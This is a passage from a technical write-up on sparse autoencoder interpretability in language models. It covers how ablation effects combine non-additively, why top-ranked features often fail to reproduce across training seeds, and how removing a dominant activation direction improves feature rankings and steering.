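Along the dominant direction, the joint effect is 16 times the sum of the single effects. As with the four Llama neurons, many components support one quantity, and removing any one of them does little damage. This also supports the idea that a direction can be necessary even when no single component carrying it is. Outside the dominant direction, the joint effect is less than half of the sum, because removing one feature leaves the unwanted parts of the others uncancelled.

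For whole features, the two departures from additivity almost cancel, so comparing only 5.50 with 5.65 would wrongly suggest that the features act independently. Delisle and Tan ran the joint test at a different numerical precision because the original one overflowed, but this change is unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference.

Cancellation can also make a feature look far more important than it is. Suppose two features each point 75 degrees away from the dominant direction, on opposite sides of it, and together reproduce the signal along it exactly. Removing both loses the whole signal, but removing only one produces 3.7 times as much total squared error, because it loses half the signal and leaves the other feature's large perpendicular component uncancelled. A ranking by single ablation would therefore put both features near the top.

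The features that rank as most important under zero ablation are largely accidents of training. When Delisle and Tan trained a second SAE on the same GPT-2 activations from a different random start, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in it, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The result depends on the replacement value. In GPT-2, the share of top features with a match rose from 5.5% under zero ablation to 83% when Delisle and Tan replaced each active feature's value with another of its non-zero values. In Pythia-1.4B, the share was only 27.5% with the same kind of replacement.

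To fix this, they remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In every model where the most important features had been unusually hard to reproduce, this raised the share with a match to at least 73%. A simpler version leaves the SAE unchanged and drops from the ranking any features aligned with the dominant direction.

The simpler version also found features that gave more control over a specific behaviour. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan tried to switch the model between "is" and "are" by changing five of the 50 top-ranked features. This never worked with the original ranking but worked 31.9% of the time with the corrected one. The gains were much smaller in GPT-2 (9.0%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (4.2%). The features that did the most damage when ablated therefore gave poor control over grammar, as the infrastructure interpretation would predict.

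SAE features also vary between training runs for reasons unrelated to massive activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that larger dictionaries overlap less between runs. A feature in one SAE may correspond to several in another, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) notes that matching features one to one cannot capture such a split. A feature that is individually necessary in one dictionary could therefore correspond to a group of partly redundant features in another, even though the model is the same.

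How an SAE is trained also affects redundancy. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a simple classifier on SAE features to recognise actions, then removed the features it weighted most heavily. With a standard SAE, removing the top 50 lowered accuracy only from 19.1% to 16.3%. Training objectives that concentrate information in fewer features made the classifier more fragile. With one of them, removing the top 500 lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%. Because the classifier was added afterwards, these results are better evidence of how the SAE distributes information than of what the original model needs.

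Ma and colleagues compared the 16 SAE features on each prompt with rotated versions that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The original features had a lower additive residual in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, rotation raised the residual from about 2% to 12%. SAE features are therefore better units for additive explanation than arbitrary directions in the same space, though pairwise terms still improved the predictions in every setting.

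Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct would be a good model for testing whether a single SAE feature can capture the collective effect of several neurons. One could train several SAEs from different random starts at a point after the critical neurons in the early layers, then look for features that disappear only when all of those neurons are off. If ablating one such feature reproduced most of the collapse in every SAE, that feature would explain the collapse in a way that no single neuron does. If the collapse still required ablating many features together, the SAEs would have replaced a redundant group of neurons with a redundant group of features.
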